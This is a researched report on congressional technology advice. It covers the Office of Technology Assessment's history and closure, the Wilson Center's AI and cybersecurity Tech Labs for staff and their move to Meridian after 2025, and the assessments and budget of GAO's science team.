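# The Wilson Center's Tech Labs and technology expertise in Congress after the Office of Technology Assessment

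## What was the Office of Technology Assessment, and why did Congress close it?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an agency of the United States Congress that studied science and technology for congressional committees from the early 1970s until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. Its subjects ranged from acid rain to polygraph tests. Congress has never reopened OTA, although members keep trying. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reported a new bill on November 2, 2026. Congress now gets technical help from two larger research agencies of its own, from technologists whom nonprofits place in its offices, and from courses for its staff. These courses include the Tech Labs, free six-week classes on cybersecurity and AI that the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, started in 2016.

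### Who advises a member of Congress

Members of the House and Senate rely first on their personal staff, the aides in their own offices, who usually cover several subjects each. Committees have separate staffs, who know their committee's field better. Nonpartisan support agencies within the legislative branch assist both. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers questions from members and staff and writes background reports, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates what legislation would cost.

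This arrangement works less well for technical questions because few members have the training to judge the answers. In a 1995 speech included in the Office of Technology Assessment's last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, counted three scientists in the House. Committees can call expert witnesses, but the witnesses who know a program best are often the ones who will spend its money, as Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Representative Sam Liccardo recently said of AI that "we need to dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress" to legislate meaningfully.

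### How OTA worked

Congress created OTA with the Technology Assessment Act of 1972. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) attributes this more to rivalry with the executive branch than to the period's environmental worries, which are often given as the reason. It argues that Congress wanted advice that did not come from the agencies it was supposed to oversee. Representative Charles Mosher told the House in 1972 that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by those agencies' experts.

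A technology assessment is a study of what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy options available, though no single definition is authoritative. The 1972 act asked for "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat who introduced the first bill, also wanted to anticipate both kinds of effect. Industry critics saw this as a plan for regulation and called it "technology arrestment". Daddario responded by stressing the information that Congress would get. Kunkle argues that the agency answered congressional requests more than it issued warnings on its own initiative.

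OTA's governing board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, with the director as a nonvoting member. A council of outside experts advised the board. Only a committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board could start an assessment. A chair could also do so on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of the committee. Other members of Congress could ask for a briefing, a workshop or a shorter background paper.

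*Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical study for the conservative Heritage Foundation, gives the fullest description of how OTA worked, and counts 15 stages. OTA staff first discussed committee staff's needs with them, and often suggested the topic themselves. They then took a written proposal to the board. If the board approved it, a small project team convened an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labor and consumer groups. The panel usually met three times. Outside contractors did large parts of the research. As many as 100 reviewers might see a draft, but the project team decided which criticisms to accept. The director and then the board had to approve the final text. Reports ran to 200 or 300 pages, took one to two years and cost about $500,000 on average.

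Leary (1995) explained in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* that OTA could not recommend a single policy in its reports; it had to lay out several and project the consequences of each. This allowed both sides of a debate to quote the same study.

OTA counted 755 publications over its life, including full assessments, background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings. Some had visible effects. Shuger's *How to revolutionize Washington with 140 people* describes an OTA study of how companies decide on energy-saving investments. Nearly all the firms insisted on getting their money back within three years, so a 10 percent tax credit did almost nothing to change their behavior, and Congress dropped the credit. Shuger admired the agency, and nobody has separated OTA's influence on such decisions from everything else that moved votes, but this finding bore directly on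 the choice Congress made.

Accounts of OTA's size differ because some count roughly the permanent staff and others count everyone who worked there. Congress capped the agency at 143 staff employees from fiscal year 1985 onward, but federal budget documents show 193 people in 1992 and 210 in 1993. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, updated in April 2020, suggests that OTA may have begun to include contractors in its count. Warner had found a similar split in 1984, with about 145 permanent staff and another 50 to 60 temporary ones. Figures for OTA's last full budget also differ, because Congress provided $22 million for fiscal 1995 and then took back $0.7 million, leaving $21.3 million.

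### The missile defense paper of 1984

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research on a defense against nuclear missiles. The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". OTA expected questions about it and hired Ashton Carter, a former OTA employee who was then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to examine whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could destroy Soviet missiles in the few minutes while their boosters were burning. In November 1983, when the work was about half done, a Republican and a Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked to receive the study before their hearings in April 1984.

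In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) based his analysis on physics because most of the proposed weapons existed only on paper. One difficulty was that the Soviet Union could build faster-burning missiles, which would leave less time to shoot them down. The American MX missile burned for three minutes. Studies for the Defense Department had shown that a missile of about the same size, with a quarter less payload, could finish burning in under one minute, while still inside the atmosphere, where some beams cannot reach. Carter judged the prospect of a successful defense too remote to be a basis for national policy.

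The paper did not follow the 15-stage route. It was a background paper, so the board did not have to approve the text. It cost $29,700, and the director could spend up to $30,000 without the board's permission. OTA sent copies to board members on April 23, and one of the two senators released it the next day. At the hearing on April 25, John Gibbons, OTA's director, read long passages aloud. Many people then took the paper as OTA's official verdict, although the board had ordered a full assessment of the subject only a month earlier.

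On June 4 the deputy secretary of defense asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper, which the Pentagon said contained "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside reviewers, who praised Carter's work and advised against withdrawing it. OTA kept the paper in print.

Warner objected that all three reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defense, and one of them, the physicist Charles Townes, had opposed the program in public. Carter had thanked another reviewer, the retired general Glenn Kent, in the paper's acknowledgments. The review was therefore less independent than such a dispute needed, though this doesn't make the physics wrong. Warner also charged that the paper exposed secrets after only an informal check by an Army office. Carter had written that the important physics was well known and that an unclassified account could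 be fully adequate.

The full assessment had the usual safeguards, including an Office of Technology Assessment advisory panel with members from Bell Labs and Sandia, a federal weapons laboratory. Carter also sat on the panel, and Warner estimated that critics of the program outnumbered sympathizers by about four to one. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that a later OTA study found the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in war, largely because of its software.

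OTA stood up to the Pentagon, and the episode is usually told as proof of its independence, but it also shows a weakness in the agency's design. The even-handed board protected OTA's slow, formal reports, but it had never approved the quick document that caused the uproar. Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican on the board, had warned in March 1984 that taking on such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA. Orrin Hatch, another Republican board member, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate. Stevens and Hatch both fought to keep the agency open eleven years later.

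### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994, and in December the Senate Republican caucus voted to recommend abolishing OTA. Senator Connie Mack, a co-author of the caucus's plan, became chairman of the subcommittee that wrote Congress's own budget.

The stated aim of closing OTA was to save money. The American Institute of Physics' *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995) reported that Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a $2.4 billion legislative budget. Closing OTA would supply about a tenth of that cut and show that Congress could abolish one of its own agencies. Defenders replied that the agency paid for itself. Representative James Walsh credited one OTA study of a plan to buy computers for the Social Security Administration with saving $368 million, enough to cover OTA's budget for more than 16 years. That figure deserves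 some caution because it came from a supporter during a floor debate.

Mack's main objection was that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, Mack's counterpart in the House, argued that CRS and GAO already had scientific staff who could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that GAO employed auditors and accountants, that CRS was busy answering members' requests, and that both faced cuts. The Senate Appropriations Committee voted to close OTA, but its reasoning is hard to reconcile with the claim of duplication. It rejected a House plan to move OTA's functions to CRS because the two agencies differed in purpose and method and a merger would damage CRS.

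Mack also complained that OTA had strayed beyond technology. The complaint had some merit, since the agency's publications in its final year included *Hospital Financing in Seven Countries* and *Risks to Students in School*, but congressional committees had asked for both.

The criticism that OTA was too slow has held up best. Representative Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, said that reports came out after Congress had written the laws they might have informed. Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, conceded that this sometimes happened, but pointed to the interim reports and testimony that staff provided along the way. George Brown, a California Democrat on the board, replied that careful analysis takes a long time, which is true but does not help a committee that has to vote before the analysis is finished.

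Accusations of bias played a smaller part in the open debate than OTA's history would suggest. Senator Jesse Helms had called its missile defense work "pernicious and distorted" in 1988, but in 1995 Mack spoke well of its research. Representative Curt Weldon, one of OTA's Republican defenders, had just helped add $800 million to missile defense programs, and he told the House that much of the argument for the increase came from OTA studies. Still, the Congressional Research Service cites a 2004 article that named belief in OTA's bias as the most significant reason Republicans opposed reviving it.

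By the Office of Technology Assessment's own account, the House voted three times within twelve hours on the same amendment to save its functions. The amendment passed comfortably the first time. It then failed by one vote when the presiding officer ended the count while two supporters were running down the aisle, and passed again after an uproar. The Senate voted the other way. A motion to fund OTA then failed on a tie in the committee that reconciled the two bills, and the agency closed at the end of September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created OTA, so the agency still exists in law, without money or staff.

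### Trust without enough users

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), Erica Goldman argues instead that OTA closed for lack of demand: it had earned the trust of both parties, but "too few members ever used it." Goldman draws on research on science advice, which holds that advice shapes decisions only when it is credible, legitimate and salient, meaning relevant to what the decision maker needs at that moment. In Goldman's view, OTA was credible and legitimate but never salient.

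In 1995 testimony, Senator Ernest Hollings said that OTA received far more requests than it could take on, while Representative Vic Fazio, also a defender, admitted that Congress had not always used it as much as it should. Both could be right, because the rules limited who could make requests. A few dozen committees and subcommittees a year could keep 200 people busy while most of the 535 members never dealt with the agency. Request counts are also a poor measure of demand because OTA's own staff solicited requests. Gibbons said, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," and Leary reported that many of the new chairs after the 1994 election had little or no knowledge of OTA.

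Lack of demand probably does not fully explain the closure. The House voted to keep OTA's functions, and one more vote in the final committee might have saved the agency. But OTA would have been much harder to cut if more members had used it.

Goldman's complaint depends on the difference between producing technical analysis for Congress and building its absorptive capacity, the ability of members and their staff to find, understand and use technical advice. A 300-page assessment adds to that capacity only if somebody in a member's office knows it exists, has time to read it before the vote, and understands enough to ask follow-up questions. OTA did some work that built this capacity. Its analysts briefed committees, 71 scientists and engineers spent a year on Capitol Hill through its fellowships, and Houghton thought the 31 members who served on its board over the years came to be among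 the best informed in Congress on science. But those numbers are small for two decades, and OTA put most of its effort into its reports.

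## What did the Wilson Center's Tech Labs teach congressional staff, and what became of them?

The Wilson Center spent years studying how to replace OTA's reports before it began training congressional staff. Congress chartered the center, formally the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, in 1968 as the official memorial to President Wilson and a link between scholarship and public affairs. It is part of the Smithsonian Institution but has its own board, and it receives both federal money and private gifts. According to the Wilson Center's *Budget Justification for the Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), Congress gave the center $15 million in fiscal 2023, and federal employees made up about a third of its staff. Its Science and Technology Innovation Program (STIP) studied how new technologies affect international relations and also made educational games.

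### A network in place of an agency

In October 2005, ten years after OTA closed, the center published three essays on the future of technology assessment, including a look back at the agency by Rodemeyer (2005). David Rejeski, who directed the project behind the essays, later helped STIP publish a much longer proposal, *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Sclove, 2010). Sclove judged OTA's reports rigorous and good value for money, but accepted the old complaint that they came too slowly. Sclove also raised objections that few members of Congress had made. OTA gave the impression that policy analysis can be objective, which hid the value judgments involved in framing a study. It covered ethical and social effects unevenly and generally overlooked interactions between seemingly unrelated technologies. It also never developed a way to find out what ordinary people would think once they knew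 the facts.

Sclove's remedy was participatory technology assessment, which brings laypeople into the study. The best-known form is the Danish consensus conference, in which a panel of citizens learns about a subject, questions experts and writes up its conclusions. American universities and nonprofits had already tried European methods of this kind at least 16 times. Such exercises usually took two to twelve months, while a typical OTA report took about two years. Sclove wanted to combine them with expert analysis because the citizens need experts to inform them.

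Housing this work in Congress would have given it standing. But Sclove thought Congress knew almost nothing about the method, and that the staff of a revived OTA would remember what had happened to the original and avoid experiments. In the short run, he saw more promise in a network of universities, science museums and policy institutes outside government, the Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology network (ECAST), and Congress could still set up an agency later.

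ECAST's *History* lists STIP among the network's five founding members and describes a launch at the Wilson Center in April 2010, with guests from Congress and the White House. On September 15, 2012, ECAST ran the American part of a worldwide citizen consultation on biodiversity, with meetings in Boston, Washington, Denver and Phoenix. The results went to a United Nations conference the following month. NASA later worked with the network on a citizen forum about its plans for asteroids, which Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative* praised as remarkable.

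Neither client for these projects was a congressional committee. Sclove's design dealt with OTA's slowness and its exposure to partisan attack, but did less about the lack of demand that Goldman later blamed for OTA's closure. In one respect it made that problem harder, because committee chairs had asked for OTA's studies and ECAST could work without any request from Congress. The Tech Labs instead started with congressional staff.

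### From cybersecurity to AI

The first course, the Congressional Cybersecurity Lab, began in January 2016 and had a waiting list within weeks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Think tank to school Hill staffers on cyber*. Jane Harman, a former California representative who then led the center, had the idea after seeing Capitol Hill staff take an interest in the center's similar course on foreign policy. Meg King, who ran the lab and later directed STIP, wanted to remove "that scary factor" from cybersecurity, which she said frightened people because they might not understand how the technology worked.

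The AI Lab followed, probably in 2018 or 2019. By June 2020 the Wilson Center (2020) was announcing the lab's sixth series, which met online. Staff of executive agencies had their own version by September 2022, when the Wilson Center's *Executive Branch AI Lab* (2022) opened a series of six virtual sessions.

The Wilson Center's *Digital Assets Lab* ran in May and June, apparently also in 2022, and was one session shorter than the others. It taught congressional staff how blockchains work and the difference between proof of work and proof of stake, two rival methods of securing them. It also covered stablecoins, central bank digital currencies, crime and regulation. By early 2025 the Wilson Center was advertising courses only on the other two subjects, AI and cybersecurity.

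The last addition was the Advanced AI Lab, which opened on July 12, 2024, with a pilot class for both congressional and executive-branch staff. A second pilot, for the executive branch alone, began that September. Only people who had completed the basic AI Lab could apply. Wilson Center application forms listed sessions on frontier AI development, safety and security, deepfakes and disinformation, cybersecurity, scientific discovery and open-source AI.

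### Inside the AI Lab

The basic AI course met for two hours on six Friday afternoons, so a participant who never missed a class got twelve hours of teaching. The Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* gives the order of subjects:

1. AI 101, the introduction
2. bias, transparency and fairness in AI systems
3. a hands-on workshop in data science and machine learning
4. national security, AI and innovation
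5. China and AI
6. AI 102, on applications and use cases

The introductory material covered what machine learning is and how neural networks work. In the workshop, participants worked through some of the problems themselves at computers. In the summer 2025 schedule, a session on "computational governance" replaced the one on bias and fairness.

The cybersecurity course relied more on role-playing. According to the Wilson Center's *Congressional Cybersecurity Lab*, each week's seminar included a tabletop exercise in which small groups acted out a response to a scenario. The organizers wrote the scenarios to show what the legislative branch can do. That focus is sensible because congressional aides are more likely to draft questions for the official who failed to protect a hacked network than to restore the network themselves.

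The labs were free, but admission was competitive. The center planned to accept no more than 25 people for each series, according to the Wilson Center's *FAQ*. It wanted mid-level and senior staff and some "exceptional rising leaders." Applicants needed a letter of recommendation from their member of Congress, or from a chief of staff if the member was too busy to write one. They did not need to be handling technology for their office. For the advanced course, the organizers wanted a mix of backgrounds and said they would probably not take several people from the same office.

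The center's requirement that applicants "aspire to a career shaping national security policy" fits awkwardly with its other conditions. It made sense for a foreign policy institute and for a course that began with cyberattacks. But the center also told applicants that AI raised questions in finance, health and education, and the aides who cover those subjects mostly do not plan careers in national security. It is hard to tell how strictly the organizers applied the requirement.

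Participants who attended at least five of the six sessions joined an alumni network, which offered private briefings, study trips and roundtables. They could also consult the roughly 150 scholars the center hosted each year. A social hour followed each weekly session. The organizers reasonably treated these contacts as part of the program's purpose, because twelve hours is enough to learn the vocabulary and some of the right questions, but an aide who faces an unfamiliar bill two years later will need to ask someone for help.

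### Masterclasses and briefings

Alumni of the labs and of the foreign policy course could return for Masterclasses, stand-alone seminars on narrower subjects such as 5G networks, AI safety or protecting critical infrastructure. One two-part series on AI and semiconductors covered first how chipmakers use AI, from design to packaging, and then the chips that run AI.

Donald McLellan summarized the lessons in the Wilson Center's *AI, Semiconductors, and the Importance of Technology Education for Policymakers*. The main lesson was how a specialized AI chip differs from a general-purpose processor, and why AI depends on it. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but the computing power needed to train AI models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, so ordinary progress in chips could not have kept up. A growing number of companies design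 AI chips, but production is a bottleneck because the most advanced factories belong to TSMC and Samsung and are mostly in Taiwan and South Korea. An aide who understood this would have been much better prepared for a debate on subsidies for American chip factories.

McLellan's list also includes the policy positions that the United States should act urgently on weaknesses in the chip supply chain, use immigration policy to attract talent, and give companies broad access to AI platforms and training data. McLellan was a partner at the investment firm BDT & MSD and co-chaired one of the center's groups of supporters. The sessions were private, and McLellan said industry participants benefited because they could learn about policy concerns "directly relevant to their work."

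Because the Masterclasses were held behind closed doors, an aide could ask a basic question without embarrassing the member, but nobody outside the room could correct a speaker. OTA had to set out several policy options, and outside reviewers read its drafts before publication. Outside correction matters more for a lesson on what Congress should do about chips than for one on how they work.

The labs usually taught aides and left them to pass on what they had learned, but STIP also briefed members of Congress directly, sometimes one at a time. With the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of members interested in AI, it ran an "AI Primer" series that included formal sessions with experts and more candid ones for staff.

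### Who paid, who taught and how many came

The teachers were technologists and scholars from companies, government and nonprofits. The labs kept their discussions off the record, to the point that the center withheld the surnames of participants who praised the course in a press release. (One of them said it had helped their office decide which AI bills to sponsor.)

Much of the money for the AI teaching came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that worked with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy first recommended $400,000 over two years for "in-depth AI policy seminars," which appear to have been the AI Lab. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)* (2020) lists another $368,440, and Open Philanthropy soon recommended $496,540 more. Further support came in April 2021, followed by the largest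 grant by far, $2,011,251 over two years. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)* (2022) dates that grant to January 2022. Excluding the 2021 grant, the total is about $3.3 million.

Open Philanthropy made the grants under its program on potential risks from advanced AI, and it hoped that the early seminars would "identify and empower influential experts" in Washington's AI debates. By 2022 it described the goal more modestly, as giving policymakers better access to technical expertise. The basic syllabus doesn't look like the work of a funder with a narrow agenda, because it had a session on China and none specifically on catastrophic risk. Only the advanced course had a separate session on AI safety. Still, the center's claim to neutrality rested partly on its charter and federal funding, while a private funder with strong views about AI paid for much of this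 program. The center disclosed gifts of $1,000 or more on its website.

The Wilson Center reported more than 1,000 alumni in March 2024 and more than 1,200 participants by early 2025. Over nine years, 1,200 people is about 130 a year, or roughly five full classes. These totals include both congressional and executive-branch staff, so the number from Congress is smaller by an unknown amount. Congress's share may also have been shrinking, since two of the three AI labs scheduled for the second half of 2024 were for the executive branch and the third was for both branches.

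### The shutdown of April 2025

Early in 2025, President Trump put the Wilson Center on a list of government operations to eliminate. A team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk, arrived at its offices around the start of April. *Inside Trump's takedown of a prominent DC think tank* (Bravender, 2025) reported that within days most of the staff were on leave, fellows had received termination notices and the center had canceled its events. *Elon Musk's task force shuts down DC think tank Wilson Center* (Daily Sabah, 2025), relaying a New York Times report, said about 130 employees were on leave. Only the five positions required by the center's charter would remain. Mark Green, the center's president and a former Republican congressman, resigned, and Natasha Jacome took over. Private donations were to go back to the donors, which would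 have hurt the labs even if their staff had stayed.

The shutdown came partway through the spring Advanced AI Lab. According to the published schedule, the lab had held two of its six sessions, and the third was due on April 4. The center was also taking applications for a congressional AI Lab that would have started on May 16.

Congress had voted to close OTA, but it took no such vote on the Tech Labs. They stopped because the executive branch dismantled the Wilson Center, which ran them. By law, the president appoints ten members of the center's board, and Congress supplied only about 30 percent of the center's budget. Congress had created OTA partly to get technical help that the executive branch did not control, which the Wilson Center's courses, though useful, could not guarantee.

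The center survived in reduced form. E&E News' *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze* described it as "a shell of its former self," and OpenOMB's *Salaries and Expenses*, a record of White House budget decisions, shows its 2026 appropriation falling from a provisional $15 million to $5 million. In spring 2026 it restarted the foreign policy course for congressional staff that had inspired the labs, now called the Congressional Fellowship Program. The Wilson Center (2026) counted 29 fellows from both parties in that session, while the old program had taken roughly 50. A second session ran from September 18 to October 30.

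The center has not brought back a technology course. The fellowship teaches foreign policy. The Wilson Center named "technology and innovation" as one of its four research areas, but the only role it has announced for its new research fellows in teaching Congress is to share their work through its congressional education program. A technology specialist might therefore speak to the staff in the fellowship on a Friday afternoon, but that would be far less instruction than six weeks on machine learning.

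### The labs at Meridian

The Tech Labs moved to the Meridian International Center with Kellee Wicker, who had succeeded King as STIP's director. Wicker became a vice president of Meridian, a nonpartisan Washington organization founded in 1960 that runs diplomatic exchanges, many for the State Department. On October 14, 2025, Meridian relaunched the labs at a reception with SeedAI, a nonprofit, according to Meridian International Center's *Tech Labs Reception* (2025). Ten days later, Meridian International Center (2025) announced a new Center for Technology, Innovation, and Space, led by Wicker.

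The labs kept much of their old format after the move. Meridian International Center's *The Meridian Tech Labs* lists a basic AI Lab, an Advanced AI Lab and a Cybersecurity Lab, all free, and participants must still attend five of six sessions to earn a certificate. The advanced course that began on September 25, 2026, met on Friday afternoons, as before, with a happy hour after each session. Its subjects now included the economic effects of AI. According to Meridian International Center, applicants who had not taken the basic lab could now show other training in AI instead.

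Meridian now claims 1,500 alumni, which would be about 300 more than in early 2025. That increase would fill a dozen classes at the Wilson Center's old limit, yet the program lost its host institution and most of a year's schedule during that period. Larger classes could account for some of the increase. Looser counting could too, since the Wilson Center's figure of 1,200 included everyone who took part, and alumni status required regular attendance. The 1,500 is best read as a rough total for ten years of teaching, and it again combines both branches of government.

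The biggest change is who can attend. The Wilson Center restricted the labs to American government staff. Meridian International Center also admits embassy staff and employees of international organizations, and in fall 2026 it offered them a pilot Diplomatic AI Lab, a two-day course on the basics of AI and AI safety. Participants have to attend both days, and Meridian offered a limited number of travel stipends to diplomats from outside Washington. The new course suits an organization devoted to diplomacy, but congressional aides, for whom Harman and King designed the first lab, are now one of several groups the program serves.

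## What do the research agencies inside Congress provide now, and what would a revived office add?

Congressional aides can take technical questions to two research agencies inside Congress, CRS and GAO. CRS usually answers quickly, and GAO has built a science team about as large as OTA was. Supporters of a revived OTA say neither agency does the job OTA did. On October 29, 2026, five House members introduced another bill to bring OTA back.

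### Quick answers from CRS

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), founded in 1914, is part of the Library of Congress and works only for Congress. It publishes reports, briefs members and aides, and answers their questions in confidence. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019), a study Congress ordered, lists CRS as the provider of "quick turnaround" support. This support consists of facts, figures and short explanations that run one to five pages and take between an hour and three weeks to prepare. A typical user is a junior aide who has to reply to a constituent's letter.

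The public reports also serve as a directory of analysts. The Congressional Research Service's *Science and Technology Issues in the 116th Congress* (2019) sorts its subjects into ten categories, including agriculture, energy and space, and lists analysts to contact. An aide can read the summary and then call someone who knows the subject.

CRS has not tried to replace OTA, and Congress turned to GAO for long assessments. Thomas (2019), in *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, reported that the Academy's panel found demand for more personal advice from CRS experts than the agency was giving. The panel also concluded that the support agencies had never recovered from two decades of staff cuts. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment*, CRS and GAO had fewer staff around 2019 than when OTA was open.

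### GAO's science team

In 2002 Congress asked GAO to pilot technology assessments, and the first covered biometrics for border security. GAO (2019) dates its permanent authority to the 2008 spending law, which let it spend up to $2.5 million on such assessments. The program grew slowly, and GAO's list has no assessments between January 2006 and July 2010. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 from 2002 to 2019, about one a year.

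In January 2019, with encouragement from Congress, GAO moved its scientists, engineers and science-program auditors into the new STAA team. The team started with 49 staff, aimed for 70 that year and expected it might eventually need 100 to 140. GAO (2022) reported 116 staff in 2021, and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025, including 42 with doctorates. That would make the team roughly as large as OTA was. But many of its staff audit federal research programs, which was not OTA's job, and 15 build data tools in an Innovation Lab.

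Between 2019 and February 2025, STAA published 32 technology assessments, 67 audits and 53 Spotlights, two-page summaries that typically take three months to produce. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 assessments since 2019, including some that are unfinished.

The full assessments are still slow. GAO issued six in 2024 and had seven or nine under way early in 2025 (its report gives both numbers). At that pace, each one takes roughly 14 to 18 months, little better than OTA's one to two years. In 2022 the commentator Matthew Mittelsteadt called GAO's research "glacial" and said it lacked dedicated experts. GAO's chief scientist replied in The Hill that the team had tripled in three years, which answers the complaint about experts better than the one about speed. GAO has since begun issuing some shorter assessments to save time.

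STAA's fastest help is informal. In 2024 it gave more than 90 technical consultations to over a dozen committees and more than 20 members or their staff, some within 24 hours. In 2023 and 2024, GAO experts commented on 17 draft bills and spent six months advising the staff of a committee that was preparing several bills on AI. Informal advice avoids the delays that OTA was criticized for, but it is much harder for outsiders to judge than a published report.

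Even the amount of informal help is uncertain. *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (Dodaro, 2025) reported more than 1,100 instances across all of GAO in fiscal 2024 and 560 in the first half of fiscal 2025. Brown later put the total for all of fiscal 2025 at just over 640. Either requests nearly stopped that spring or, more likely, GAO changed what it counts.

GAO also does some teaching. Its chief scientist holds weekly office hours in a House office building, and ten science events there, starting in April 2024, drew staff from 14 committees and 50 members' offices.

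### What an assessment contains

GAO's 2023 assessment of AI in natural hazard modeling is a good example of the longer studies. According to GAO, machine learning can improve and speed up forecasts of severe storms, hurricanes, floods and wildfires, but a shortage of data and a lack of trust limit its use. The assessment offers five policy options, such as closing the data gaps that make forecasts less accurate in rural areas. Like OTA's reports, it doesn't choose among the options. GAO decided in 2019 to include policy options regularly, after members and aides asked for them.

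A committee deciding what weather research to fund could use this study directly, but it would be less useful to a member deciding how to regulate AI companies. Eight titles on GAO's 2026 list mention AI. Three concern medicine, and three concern generative AI, including its training data and environmental effects. The other two deal with hazard modeling and cybersecurity. Judging by the titles, none is mainly about whether AI companies' safety evaluations are reliable or whether export controls on chips can work. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), in which think tanks and academics ask Congress to restart OTA, names both as questions Congress now faces.

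GAO's process resembles OTA's in its use of outside experts, but members of Congress have much less to do with it.

| | OTA | STAA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a study | A committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board | Either chamber, a committee with jurisdiction, or the comptroller general, who heads GAO |
| Who is in charge | A board of 12 members of Congress, split evenly by party | The comptroller general, who serves a single 15-year term |
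| Outside experts | An advisory panel for each study, which usually met three times | Interviews, plus a one- or two-day expert meeting where needed |
| Review | As many as 100 reviewers, then the director and the board | Internal checks and outside peer reviewers |
| Time | One to two years | Roughly 14 to 18 months |

OTA's board could block a study, but it also gave a dozen members of Congress a reason to defend the agency. STAA has no such board, so politicians never vote on its reports, and few of them have a personal stake in its survival.

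STAA also starts many assessments on its own initiative. This is unusual at GAO, which spent 97 percent of its project resources in fiscal 2018 on work that Congress had requested or required. The practice lets STAA look ahead and serve several committees at once, as it did with a 2023 assessment of fusion energy meant for four committees and eight other interested members. But Goldman blamed OTA's closure on a shortage of users, and committees may not read studies they didn't request.

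### The 2019 study and its critics

Congress ordered the 2019 study partly to find out whether it needed a new agency. The Academy, an independent nonprofit, appointed a panel of five, including David Rejeski, who had directed the Wilson Center's earlier project on technology assessment. The study team reviewed documents and interviewed 127 people. Only 24 were current congressional staff, and Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, was the only sitting member. Some aides never replied, and others said they were too busy. The team therefore heard from few of the people whose needs the panel was trying to establish, although the missing aides support the panel's finding that congressional offices were overstretched.

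The panel identified six kinds of help that Congress needs. It found that CRS already supplied quick answers and GAO supplied technology assessments. The gaps were in access to outside experts, personal consultation, short and medium-length reports, and horizon scanning, which means spotting issues before they reach Congress. The panel thought a new OTA could do such work well but would be hard to establish and politically vulnerable. It advised Congress to strengthen CRS and GAO instead, and to add a small office under an eminent science adviser. The adviser would help committees hire their own experts and would commission horizon scanning.

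Some interviewees doubted that GAO's "audit culture" suited forward-looking work. An auditor checks what a program did against a standard, while a technology assessment often deals with things nobody has built yet. The panel thought GAO could manage both but would need time to earn a reputation for science.

Schuman and Graves (2019) reviewed the study in *Evaluating the 2019 NAPA Report* for two advocacy groups that wanted a stronger Congress. Schuman and Graves objected that the panel gave too much weight to politics and ignored how a bipartisan board can protect analysts, according to *OTA Revival Hits A Wall* (Office of Rep. Sean Casten, 2019). Michael McCord, a panel member, answered that the panel had to consider whether a new agency could survive because Congress had consistently failed to agree on reopening OTA. Yuri Beckelman, an aide to Representative Mark Takano, said at the study's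 release that the adviser's office would be "much less defendable" than an agency with a board.

Beckelman was probably right about the adviser, since a single official with a small staff would have few allies in a budget fight. McCord's point is harder to dismiss, because the board that Schuman and Graves admired did not save OTA.

The House passed a spending bill with $6 million to restart OTA, while Senate appropriators waited for the study panel's advice. The final law for 2020 left the money out, and Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die* attributed this largely to the study.

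Congress expanded STAA but still has no science adviser. In July 2026 the federal National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published a draft bill, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), that would create one. The adviser would answer members' requests, hold monthly briefings and help committees recruit specialists. The Academy's panel had wanted someone widely respected among scientists, but the draft limits the choice to six employees of CRS and STAA. Either chamber could remove the adviser by resolution, which would give little protection to one who gave unwelcome advice.

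GAO said in 2025 that it had "substantially closed" the four gaps. It based this self-assessment mostly on counts of publications, events and consultations.

### A budget caught in another fight

STAA depends on GAO's budget, which Congress sets every year. On June 23, 2025, a House subcommittee approved $415 million for GAO for fiscal 2026, down from $811.9 million. Gene Dodaro, then the comptroller general, warned that GAO would have to cut at least 2,200 jobs, or 63 percent of its workforce, and would lose "highly specialized talent" in science, MeriTalk reported. Democrats on the panel said the cut reflected White House anger over GAO's investigations into whether the administration could withhold money that Congress had approved, a dispute unrelated to technology assessment.

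The cut did not become law. GAO received $811.9 million for 2026, the same as the two previous years and less than the $933.9 million it had requested. A flat budget still forces an agency to shrink when pay and prices rise. FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* reported that almost 200 employees had left. Orice Williams Brown, the acting comptroller general, told the House that GAO might take longer to start new studies.

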